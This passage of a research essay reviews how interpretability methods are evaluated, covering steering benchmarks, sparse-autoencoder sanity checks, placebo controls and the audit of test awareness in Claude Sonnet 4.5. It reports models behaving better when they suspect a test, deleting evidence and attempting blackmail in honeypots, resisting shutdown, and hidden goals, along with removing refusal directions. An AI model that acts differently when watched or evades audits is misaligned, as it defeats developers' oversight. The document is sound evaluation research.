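The simplest steering method, *DiffMean*, subtracts the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. If w is that difference, scaled to length 1, the model continues with

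h′ = h + αw

where α is the strength. The SAE method instead adds the direction of the latent whose description matches the concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

They also fine-tuned the models, in one case with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering. The table gives averages over both models and all layers.

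| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Prompting, fine-tuning and DiffMean all steered better than the SAE. Several other simple methods steered worse, including the linear probe, which was among the best detectors. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post recalled the same pattern from experiments in 2023, in which probe directions classified well but could not steer, while differences between class averages did both. Because the best baseline for detection can be a poor one for steering, researchers should choose a separate baseline for each.

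A classifier that only counted words detected concepts almost as well as the SAE, even when the SAE used labels. Vocabulary alone was evidently enough to identify many of the concepts in the test texts, so the detection scores are weak evidence of what the models represent.

Wu and colleagues tried to be fair to SAEs by using the training labels to choose the latent with the best AUC. This greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. They also acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss broader ideas, so the poor results are partly due to the descriptions.

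### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up this last point. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each SAE latent, they calculated the share of tokens in a post on which the latent was active. They treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post had a given tag, and scored the predictions by

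calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct positive predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed posts. The factor c depends on how common the tag is. With the settings used, each false alarm for a tag on 1% of posts counts about ten times as much as a miss, so latents that rarely respond to other subjects score best.

Jørgensen and Hansen then discarded tags with too few posts, along with latents that scored low on a separate measure of steering ability. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They steered Gemma 2 9B by fixing each chosen latent at a high value, which they selected separately for each pair.

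On several of the 11 sites, the SAE came close to AxBench's LoRA score, although prompting remained better. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's, so a more generous test isn't the only reason for the improvement. Better labels aren't the only reason either, because the latents the procedure selected steered better than random ones even under their old descriptions.

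Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, and present choosing a strength for each feature as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues report that they also chose the strength separately for every concept, so this difference can't explain the gain.

The comparison with LoRA breaks two of the matching rules. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting did clearly better on these concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions, and LoRA might have improved too. The concepts were also selected differently. AxBench sampled its 500 from a catalogue, while the reply kept the 50 latent-tag pairs that looked best out of an SAE's 131,000 latents and all the eligible tags. A developer usually starts with a concept and needs a way to steer towards it. A test that starts with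 concepts an SAE handles well does not measure how often the SAE would provide one.

The reply shows that training without labels can produce directions that steer much better than AxBench suggested, so SAEs work as intended more often than they had seemed to. However, the full method is no longer unsupervised, because people's tags determine which latents it uses and what they mean. Someone with the tagged posts could also calculate DiffMean or train ReFT-r1, but Jørgensen and Hansen tried neither on their concepts. Their procedure also loses an advantage of unsupervised learning, since it can't select a latent for a concept that nobody has tagged.

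To repeat the comparison fairly, researchers would choose the concepts before examining the SAE, give every method the same tagged posts, and count a concept as a failure if the SAE has no suitable latent.

### Supervised dictionaries as an upper reference

A supervised method can also show how much improvement is possible. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) build a supervised dictionary of features directly from concepts already known to be relevant to a task, then compare the SAE's dictionary with it.

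In one example, the model should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The relevant concepts include the two names and their order. A good dictionary should keep these concepts separate and let researchers change one without affecting the others.

Suppose edits to SAE latents change the model's answer as intended 60% of the time. If edits to the supervised features succeed 65% of the time, the SAE is close to what this kind of edit can achieve, but if they succeed 95% of the time, it falls well short. The comparison does not require the SAE to have learned the same features, so an SAE with a different but equally useful set can also score well.

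On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the newer SAE designs were competitive with the supervised features. This result is more favourable than AxBench's, but it comes from one narrow task and a small model. A supervised dictionary also gives only an approximate upper limit, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong concepts or built poor features for them.

In AxBench, ReFT-r1 serves as a similar reference. It steers along a single direction, as the SAE does, but scored 0.543 compared with the SAE's 0.165. Better directions therefore existed at those layers, so being limited to one direction doesn't fully explain the SAE's low score.

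### How many models a comparison needs

A fair comparison can still mislead if it includes too few models. Suppose an investigator audits each of n model organisms twice, with and without a tool, and the tool raises the average score by 4 points (all the numbers in this example are invented). The gain differs from model to model, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the average gain is

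4 ± 1.96 × 10/√n

| Models | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 points | −0.4 to 8.4 |
| 80 | 2.2 points | 1.8 to 6.2 |

With 20 models, the data are compatible with a tool that has no effect and with one that adds 8 points. Using four times as many models halves the margin of error, so 80 models give clear evidence of a gain, though it could be as small as 2 points. If the true gain is 4 points, a researcher needs about 50 models for an 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero.

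Testing the tool and the baseline on the same models makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points because some models are much easier to audit than others. If the researcher tested the tool on 80 models and the baseline on a different 80, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −2.2 to 10.2 points.

Auditing the same model many times reduces the noise in that model's score, but it can't show whether the tool works on other models. Models that share a behaviour also aren't fully independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so a tool that happens to suit one behaviour can improve results on four models at once. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about new behaviours should calculate the average gain for each behaviour and base the confidence interval on those 14 averages.

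## Whether success on a task shows understanding

With enough models and fair baselines, researchers can establish that a method beats its rivals and still be wrong about why.

### Why a false insight should fail

Marks's main reason for testing interpretability on practical tasks is that an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it. His standard example is saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports two tests of whether the maps depend on the network they are supposed to explain.

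"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests for maps that highlight the parts of an image relevant to a classifier's output. The first replaces a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redraws the map after each step. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

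The results differed between methods. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This map changed substantially in both tests, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random. The signs of the values no longer had any relation to the original map, but a person judging by eye could easily have missed that. A simple edge detector also produced similar pictures.

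A practical task could have exposed the problem even if no one had thought of these tests. If a saliency method produces the same map for a working classifier and a faulty one, a developer who uses the map to look for the fault will soon discover that it doesn't help.

The choice of images also matters, because a test can distinguish a correct explanation from an edge detector only if the two would give different answers. In a photograph of a single bird, both may highlight the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. It reports that Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of an untrained network.

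*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing interpretability methods in general by comparing their findings on a trained network with those on a randomised one. The title alludes to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs. When applied to probing, the comparison eliminated some false discoveries and greatly reduced other effects. The paper calls the comparison a low bar because a method can depend on the trained weights and still explain them wrongly.

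### Succeeding without understanding

A method can also do well on a practical task for reasons unrelated to understanding. It might use a shortcut, such as deleting the gendered words from the biographies. The information a task asks for might also be available in the model's input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined systems that, like activation oracles, describe a model's activations in words. On some tests, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the system could learn from the input text, so a good score on those tests isn't evidence that the system has read anything from the activations.

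An investigator may also succeed by guessing well. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on components of a language model and describes what each component does. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with those in six published analyses. However, Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses, and it could infer others from superficial cues. A version given a fixed set of experimental results did about as well as the agent, which made an average of 14 tool calls per component, so the extra investigation brought little or no advantage in this comparison.

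The published answers were not fully reliable either. One analysis had described an attention head as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that disagreed with the published description might have been right.

A third possibility is that the success comes from extra supervision. If a researcher uses labels to pick the best of tens of thousands of SAE latents, a good score may reflect the labels and the size of the dictionary more than the quality of the latents.

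### How partly random SAEs scored

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs for this weakness in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents, then measured reconstruction by

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

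where E is an average over the data. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0.

A design could reconstruct its input well and still miss nearly every true feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, and almost all of those were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched just 3 of the 3,200 features.

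Real models have no such answer key, so the researchers compared trained SAEs with partly random controls. An SAE's *encoder* determines when each latent activates, and its *decoder* holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. One control kept the decoder at its random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder. A third let each decoder direction turn at most 37 degrees from its random start. The table shows the results for BatchTopK at one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

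| SAE | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test checks whether changing latents can make the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French. The interpretability score measures how well a language model predicts, from a description of a latent, which texts would activate it. The summary scores for controls and trained SAEs respectively are 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for detection, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing.

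Their conclusion that the controls match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. The detection and editing figures come from different controls, and no control in the table equals the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the other comparisons are weak evidence that the controls perform equally well.

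The controls could also learn, so the results don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. An SAE with a random decoder can still learn when its latents should activate. A direction that turns by 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature it was initially orthogonal to, where 1 means the same direction. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the measures. The results do show that an SAE can detect concepts fairly well using untrained decoder directions. With 73,728 latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance, and the test uses labels to find them.

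*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applied a similar control to its own result. It used an SAE to detect the effect of supervised fine-tuning on a model, and found a change far larger than the variation between training runs (a z-score of −15.9). When a single set of random directions replaced the trained SAE, the z-score was −16.4. The trained SAE was therefore needed to name the features that had changed, but not to detect the change. The control could not show whether those names were right.

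### What each kind of evidence supports

The objection that a proxy task must rule out rival explanations comes from a larger argument about evidence. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their main example is a model refusing harmful requests.

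| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusal? | A probe can predict refusal from this layer. | The model computes refusal at this layer. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the only mechanism, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks. |
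| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

If h is the activations and y is whether the model refuses, the first two levels correspond to

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

p(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y)

Here "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to h̃ instead of observing them. The first inequality can hold without the second, for example if an earlier layer affects both the activations and the refusal through separate paths.

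Even the result of an intervention is usually consistent with several explanations. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, several steering vectors completely stopped it from mentioning that it was being tested. According to Google DeepMind, not all of these vectors made it more willing to commit blackmail in the tests. The vectors evidently changed different things inside the model, but a task that counted only mentions of testing would have given them all the same score.

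Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the method had established. The study was a pilot and inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Still, it is easy to overclaim. Someone who shows that altering a set of components changes a behaviour may call those components "the mechanism", even though other components could produce the same behaviour. Researchers can partly guard against this by testing both whether the components can restore the behaviour and whether disrupting them removes it.

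A developer who doesn't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working. Joshi and colleagues accept that a method that works may be enough for exploration, but they point out that edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone rephrases the question, and that steering vectors can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

They also concede that counterfactual evidence is exceptionally hard to get. Demanding it for every claim would rule out most useful research. The levels are more helpful as a guide to how claims should be worded. A company can justify using a probe as an alarm by showing that the probe predicts refusal on the kinds of input the company receives, but the company would need an intervention to claim that the model relies on what the probe detects.

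### Whether task scores displace understanding

Some critics think that judging interpretability by tasks will leave researchers understanding less. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post replying to Google DeepMind, distinguishes learning something real about a model from improving a chosen measure. Working with model internals takes more resources than writing prompts, yet researchers who do it have to beat those who only write prompts on the same measure. The post predicts that work will survive if it beat the baselines, whether or not anyone learned anything from it.

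A tool like the natural-language autoencoder could raise an audit's success rate without giving the auditor a trustworthy account of the model. Anthropic, which developed the method, acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include structure that isn't there.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objects to planning research around its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some researchers should pursue it, but expects too many researchers to choose undirected work because they enjoy it.

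The history of SHIFT gives the critics some support, because turning it into an automatic score removed the need for anyone to interpret a feature. But the score's designers could have built it so that it still depended on understanding.

### Tasks that test an explanation

Google DeepMind's answer to the critics is that a proxy task can consist of a prediction. If researchers think they understand a behaviour, they should be able to say what will happen in an experiment they haven't yet run, and the result can prove them wrong. Google DeepMind suggests several forms:

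- *A minimal change to a prompt.* The researcher predicts that a small edit will stop a behaviour, as the clearer instruction did when Gemini resisted shutdown.
- *A handcrafted adversarial example.* Someone who thinks a model refuses requests because of alarming words should be able to write a harmless request that it refuses and a harmful one that it answers.
- *The effect of an intervention.* The claim that a single direction in the activations controls refusal implies that removing this direction will make the model comply with harmful requests. Experiments confirmed this.

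Another intervention tested an accidental finding. Researchers studying why models invent facts found SAE latents that seemed to activate depending on whether the model had information about the person or thing in the prompt. They inferred that the model represents which entities it recognises. If so, steering with these latents should change whether it answers. Steering made the model invent answers when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, and could also make it say it didn't know the answers to simple questions.

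Google DeepMind warns that interfering with a model saying "I don't know" would make a bad benchmark task, because there are many ways to find a vector that does this. It found the steering result interesting because the search that produced the latents did not involve refusals. If the researchers had searched for vectors that changed refusals, they would have learned very little from the same result.

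The result should also concern the model's behaviour. Google DeepMind considers it better evidence to show that a vector made from test-related prompts makes the model more likely to blackmail than to show that an SAE latent has a causal effect and seems to represent testing, judging by the texts that activate it.

This answers the objection that tasks can't test understanding. The incentive that worries the critics remains, because a leaderboard is easier to run than a series of predictions. A correct prediction also doesn't show that an explanation is complete. For example, even when an intervention that removes the refusal direction succeeds, the model may also have other ways of refusing.

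### Placebo outputs

A tool can improve an investigator's performance for reasons unrelated to the content of its output, for example by prompting the investigator to ask more varied questions. A placebo can reveal this. The placebo has the same format but contains no correct information about the target model, such as the tool's output for a different model. The investigator should not know whether it has been given the placebo.

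*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a placebo to test written explanations of a model's predictions. The task was to judge the size of the model's error. Accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the placebo, an explanation written for another case. These differences were well within what chance could produce. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right explanation and to 3.90 with the placebo, although the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Without the placebo, someone might have taken the extra confidence as a sign that the explanations were informative.

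Suppose an agent audits 200 models with hidden behaviours under three conditions, using one of two tools (the numbers are invented).

| Condition | Success with tool A | Success with tool B |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40% | 40% |
| Placebo output | 52% | 30% |
| Real output | 58% | 42% |

Tool A has an uplift of 18 points, but the placebo alone gives 12. Only the remaining 6 points depend on the output being about the right model. Suppose the agent succeeds on 22 models with the real output but not the placebo, and on 10 models with the placebo but not the real output. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is then

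6 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(32 − 12²/200) / 200 = 6 ± 5.5 points

so the true benefit of the content could be anywhere from about half a point to 11.5 points.

Tool B shows why the condition without a tool is still necessary. The agent scores 12 points higher with the tool's real output than with the placebo, twice the difference for tool A, but only 2 points higher than with no tool. Most of the 12 points come from the placebo misleading the agent. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) makes the same point about tests that give agents either a correct or an incorrect answer. The difference in performance between the two conditions combines the benefit of correct information with the harm of incorrect information.

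The best placebo depends on the claim. Pando found that most white-box tools mainly reflected the content of the input. To test for this, researchers could run the tool on the unmodified base model with the same prompt, which keeps the content and removes whatever is specific to the target. For claims about a group of features, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses random groups of the same size in the same layers, so that only the connection to the concept differs.

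If investigators do better on a task with a tool than with a placebo version of it or no tool, the tool has given them real information about the target. They may still have used it to reach the right answer for the wrong reason, so researchers also need to test the explanation itself.

### New variants and registered predictions

In one such test, the designers announce a variant of the task only after the researchers have fixed their method. After the biographies task, for example, they could replace gender with one of the less visible cues on which word deletion would probably fail.

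The new variant may simply be harder, however. *CleanScore* (2026) faces the same problem in checking whether language models have seen published test questions. It compares scores on the published questions with scores on newly written forms of them, and cautions that its internal checks don't show the two to be interchangeable. Designers of interpretability tasks can reduce the problem by running a fixed baseline on both versions and calculating

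excess drop = (method's old score − its new score) − (baseline's old score − its new score)

If the method's performance drops much more than the baseline's, this suggests that the method relied on something peculiar to the original task. The baseline must not exploit the same peculiarity, or its performance will drop too and the method's reliance will be harder to detect.

Researchers can also register predictions before they intervene on a model. They would write down the prompts, the exact change to the activations, the expected size of the effect and the results that would count against their explanation. This prevents them from trying many steering strengths and then presenting the one that worked as confirmation.

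A registered prediction is informative only if people without the explanation would have predicted a different result. "Removing this direction will reduce refusals" is a weak prediction, because damaging the model in almost any way might do that. It becomes stronger if the researchers add that the model will still answer harmless questions normally, and that removing random directions of the same size will have little effect. They could also ask a colleague who has seen only the model's outputs to register predictions for the same experiments. If the colleague does equally well, the experiments have not shown that examining the activations helped the researchers predict the results.

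## Linking a proxy task to the safety use it stands for

A tool works on its proxy task if it beats fair baselines, outperforms a placebo and yields correct registered predictions. A developer still needs to know whether it would work on a future system. Researchers need an argument that connects success on the proxy task to success on that system, and writing down every step makes the argument easier for others to criticise.

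### Writing the link as a chain

Google DeepMind gives a short example that starts with the aim of catching an AI scheming against its developers, narrows to identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems, and ends with a model organism whose goal the investigators don't know. The table lists the steps for a test in which researchers implant a quirk, such as a habit of mentioning submarines.

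| Step | Hidden goals | Assumption that joins it to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Target use | Stop the release of a future system that has a hidden goal | A developer who learns of the goal in time can confirm it and will act on it. |
| What the tool must do there | Lead an auditor to a goal that nobody planted or described | A planted quirk resembles such a goal in everything the tool relies on. |
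| Proxy task | Lead an investigator to a quirk that researchers planted in a current model | The investigator succeeds because of the tool. |
| What the proxy measures | The share of models for which the investigator's report matches the answer key | |

Researchers can test the assumption about the investigator with a placebo and a chat-only baseline. The assumption that quirks resemble hidden goals is much harder to test. A quirk shows up in ordinary answers, while a hidden goal may affect behaviour only when the model detects an opportunity to pursue it, so a tool that reads activations on ordinary prompts could find every quirk and miss the goal. How the behaviour arose also matters, since logit lens scores for one quirk about submarines varied twentyfold with the training method. Google DeepMind doubts that searching the training data, which worked in Anthropic's auditing game, would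 uncover a real hidden goal.

Putting a rough probability on each assumption shows where more evidence would help most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three assumptions in the table are independent and have probabilities of 90%, 40% and 80%. The probability that all three hold is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29%. Proving that developers would always act on a finding would raise the 90% to 100% and the combined probability to 32%. Better model organisms that raised the 40% to 80% would double the combined probability to 58%.

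### How far a pass should raise belief

Google DeepMind's test for a proxy task, whether success would change a researcher's mind, leaves open by how much. As in the earlier calculation for a failed test, u is the prior probability that a tool works in the target use, and a and b are the shares of working and useless tools that pass. After a pass, the probability becomes

ua / [ua + (1 − u)b]

Suppose that u is 20% and a is 80% (the numbers in this example are invented). Of 100 such tools, 20 work, and 16 of those pass. The value of a pass depends on how many of the 80 useless tools also pass.

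| Useless tools that pass | Working tools among all that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 of 48 | 33% | 8% |
| 10% | 16 of 24 | 67% | 5% |

Blocking shortcuts therefore improves a test more than making it easier for working tools to pass. If every working tool passed but 40% of useless ones did too, a pass would raise the probability that a tool works to only 38%.

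A team that can't build a strict test can combine several weak ones. If each weak test lets through 40% of useless tools, passing two raises the probability that a tool is useful to 50%, and passing three raises it to 67%, the same as one strict test. This assumes the tests have unrelated weaknesses. If the same tools pass all three, the probability stays at 33%. Many tests of hidden behaviours share the weakness that prompting alone can recover what the researchers planted.

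Researchers can estimate b by testing tools they know to be useless, such as placebos. They can't estimate a the same way, because no tool is known to find hidden goals in future systems.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known use of interpretability in a real audit links a proxy task to a safety use. Google DeepMind describes the safety use as stopping models from acting differently when someone tests them, and the proxy task as suppressing this behaviour in a current model that shows it. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's tests of the model, contains the details of the audit.

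The main test used 100 *honeypots*, staged situations in which a model could gain from misconduct. In one, company emails reveal that a compliance scan will soon expose the model's own wrongdoing, and the model can delete the evidence without this being recorded. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But in over 80% of them it also remarked that it might be in a test, so the lower rate could mean that it behaves better or only that it is better at spotting tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception, also could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it found (Fortune, 2025).

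Anthropic's researchers first looked for signs of test awareness inside the model. They used an SAE to compare an early version from post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, with the final version. The feature whose activation rose most on the honeypot prompts was one for fake or suspicious content. The researchers then assembled 14 vectors that might represent test awareness. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario."

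Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Misconduct rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors, while most of the others gave rates of 1–5% or zero. The usually quoted figure of 8% is therefore close to the maximum over 14 attempts. Eight cases in 100 are also compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and that range doesn't account for choosing the best vector.

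Steering had a smaller effect on other tests. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, steering produced one or a few cases of misconduct, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% without steering. Steering produced no misconduct on a test about financial crimes. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model's good behaviour did not depend only on recognising tests.

The steering could also have raised misconduct by other means. Anthropic considered three side effects.

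| Possible side effect | Evidence against it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. | Steering against ten random SAE features produced no misconduct. | The random vectors matched the other SAE vectors in length, but not the four made from prompts. |
| The vectors also contain concepts of ethics or misconduct. | The contrasting prompts mention neither, and the texts that activate the SAE features don't suggest it. | Anthropic could not definitively exclude it. |
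| Steering damages the model's reasoning. | A classifier removed garbled answers before scoring. | In one case the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning aloud, which is unusual even when the model misbehaves naturally. |

Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without steering. It sampled ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the activations of four of the SAE features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. Together, these checks make it likely that test awareness had some effect on the model's behaviour, but they don't establish how large the effect was.

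Google DeepMind and Anthropic explain the behaviour differently. Google DeepMind says the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence of such a strategy and suspected that recognising a test simply reminded the model of its ethical principles. If Anthropic is right, the steering removed a reminder, and its success is weak evidence that steering would also work on a future model that behaves well in tests to deceive its developers.

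### Models with a known response to tests

The correct rate of misconduct in the honeypots is unknown because nobody knows what Sonnet 4.5 would have done if it had believed they were real. Hua and colleagues (2025) built a model organism for which the correct result is known. It writes type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of value a variable holds) during evaluations and omits them in normal use. It treats any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. When steered towards believing that it was in normal use, the model wrote fewer type hints.

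Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so concepts of misconduct hidden in the vector can't explain this result. Steering could also remove type hints just by making the code sloppier, so controls such as random vectors are still necessary. The task is also less realistic, as tasks with known answers usually are, because the researchers taught the model to respond to a particular cue, whereas Sonnet 4.5 inferred from the situations themselves that they were staged.

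Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, narrowed the gap between a proxy task and its safety use. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 synthetic documents about fictional models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its written reasoning. The trained model responds to various signs of testing rather than a single cue, and the original model also tends to recognise these signs.

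They steered the model with a vector from Hua and colleagues' work and, separately, told it in the prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Prompts | No intervention | Steered towards normal use | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
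| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering nearly eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon, but most of the symbol's use remained on exam-like questions, where the model had almost always produced it. If Sonnet 4.5 responded similarly, steering removed only part of its test awareness, and the 8% could understate how much it would misbehave in real use. The instruction worked much better, but it directly contradicted the condition the researchers had taught the model. A model that suspects a scenario is staged has little reason to believe an instruction saying it is real.

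Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether interpretability tools built on the original model could predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUC was 0.66 for the best version of probes, 0.72 for the best version of the Jacobian lens and 0.63 for the best version of activation oracles. All three were close to chance on at least one set.

This is a poor result for tools that auditors might use to detect unspoken test awareness, although the symbol is an imperfect label for it. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on those where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). Honeypots arouse that suspicion, so the tools might do better or worse on them than they did here.

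### Interpretability in the audits of 2026

Anthropic has kept using interpretability in its audits. In February 2026, it described activation oracles, attribution graphs (the maps that circuit tracing produces) and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the method helped researchers find the training data responsible. Anthropic has also used "non-assistant persona sampling", which appears to be related to user persona sampling, to investigate test awareness and deception by omission.

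The table compares these tools with their results on the proxy tasks.

| Tool in Anthropic's audits | Results on proxy tasks |
|---|---|
| SAE features | Revealed a user's gender well, but added little in AuditBench and nothing in Pando |
| Activation oracles | Best white-box tool on secret words, some help on the easiest AuditBench models, none in predicting the effects of prompt edits |
| Attribution graphs | No help in Pando |
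| Natural-language autoencoder | Helped in an earlier auditing game, but not in predicting the effects of prompt edits |
| Persona sampling | Among the best techniques for extracting secrets, and in AuditBench when a second model wrote the inputs |

The tools that won on proxy tasks are therefore only some of the ones in use. Using the others may be reasonable, because an auditor can try many tools at once, and a tool that is usually wrong can still be worth running if it occasionally provides a lead that the auditor can confirm another way. In the case of the foreign-language answers, the tool led the researchers to training data that they could inspect. Most of the proxy tasks instead score a single tool by the investigator's final answer. But a laboratory may also favour tools it has already built, and one success in an audit doesn't show that a simpler tool would have failed.

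Test awareness has remained central to these audits. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked for unspoken test awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos and studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that test awareness had only modestly affected behaviour so far. Anthropic evidently now uses the method from the 2025 audit when it examines new models, so the method's untested assumptions matter more.

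### Judging interpretability by the actions it enables

Proxy tasks usually end when the investigator gives an answer, but the target use requires someone to act on that answer. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes evaluating interpretability research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability. Under its definition, an action counts only if people would not have taken it without the insight from interpretability.

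One proposal is to rate research on two scales. *Concreteness* runs from a vague remark that a finding could inform safety research to exact instructions for using it. *Validation* runs from an untested suggestion to systematic evidence that acting on the finding has useful results. Under the same proposal, researchers should also show that a method beats prompting and fine-tuning, holds up across different settings and does not damage other abilities. Exploratory work is still considered essential. Vague claims are common even where people try to avoid them. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

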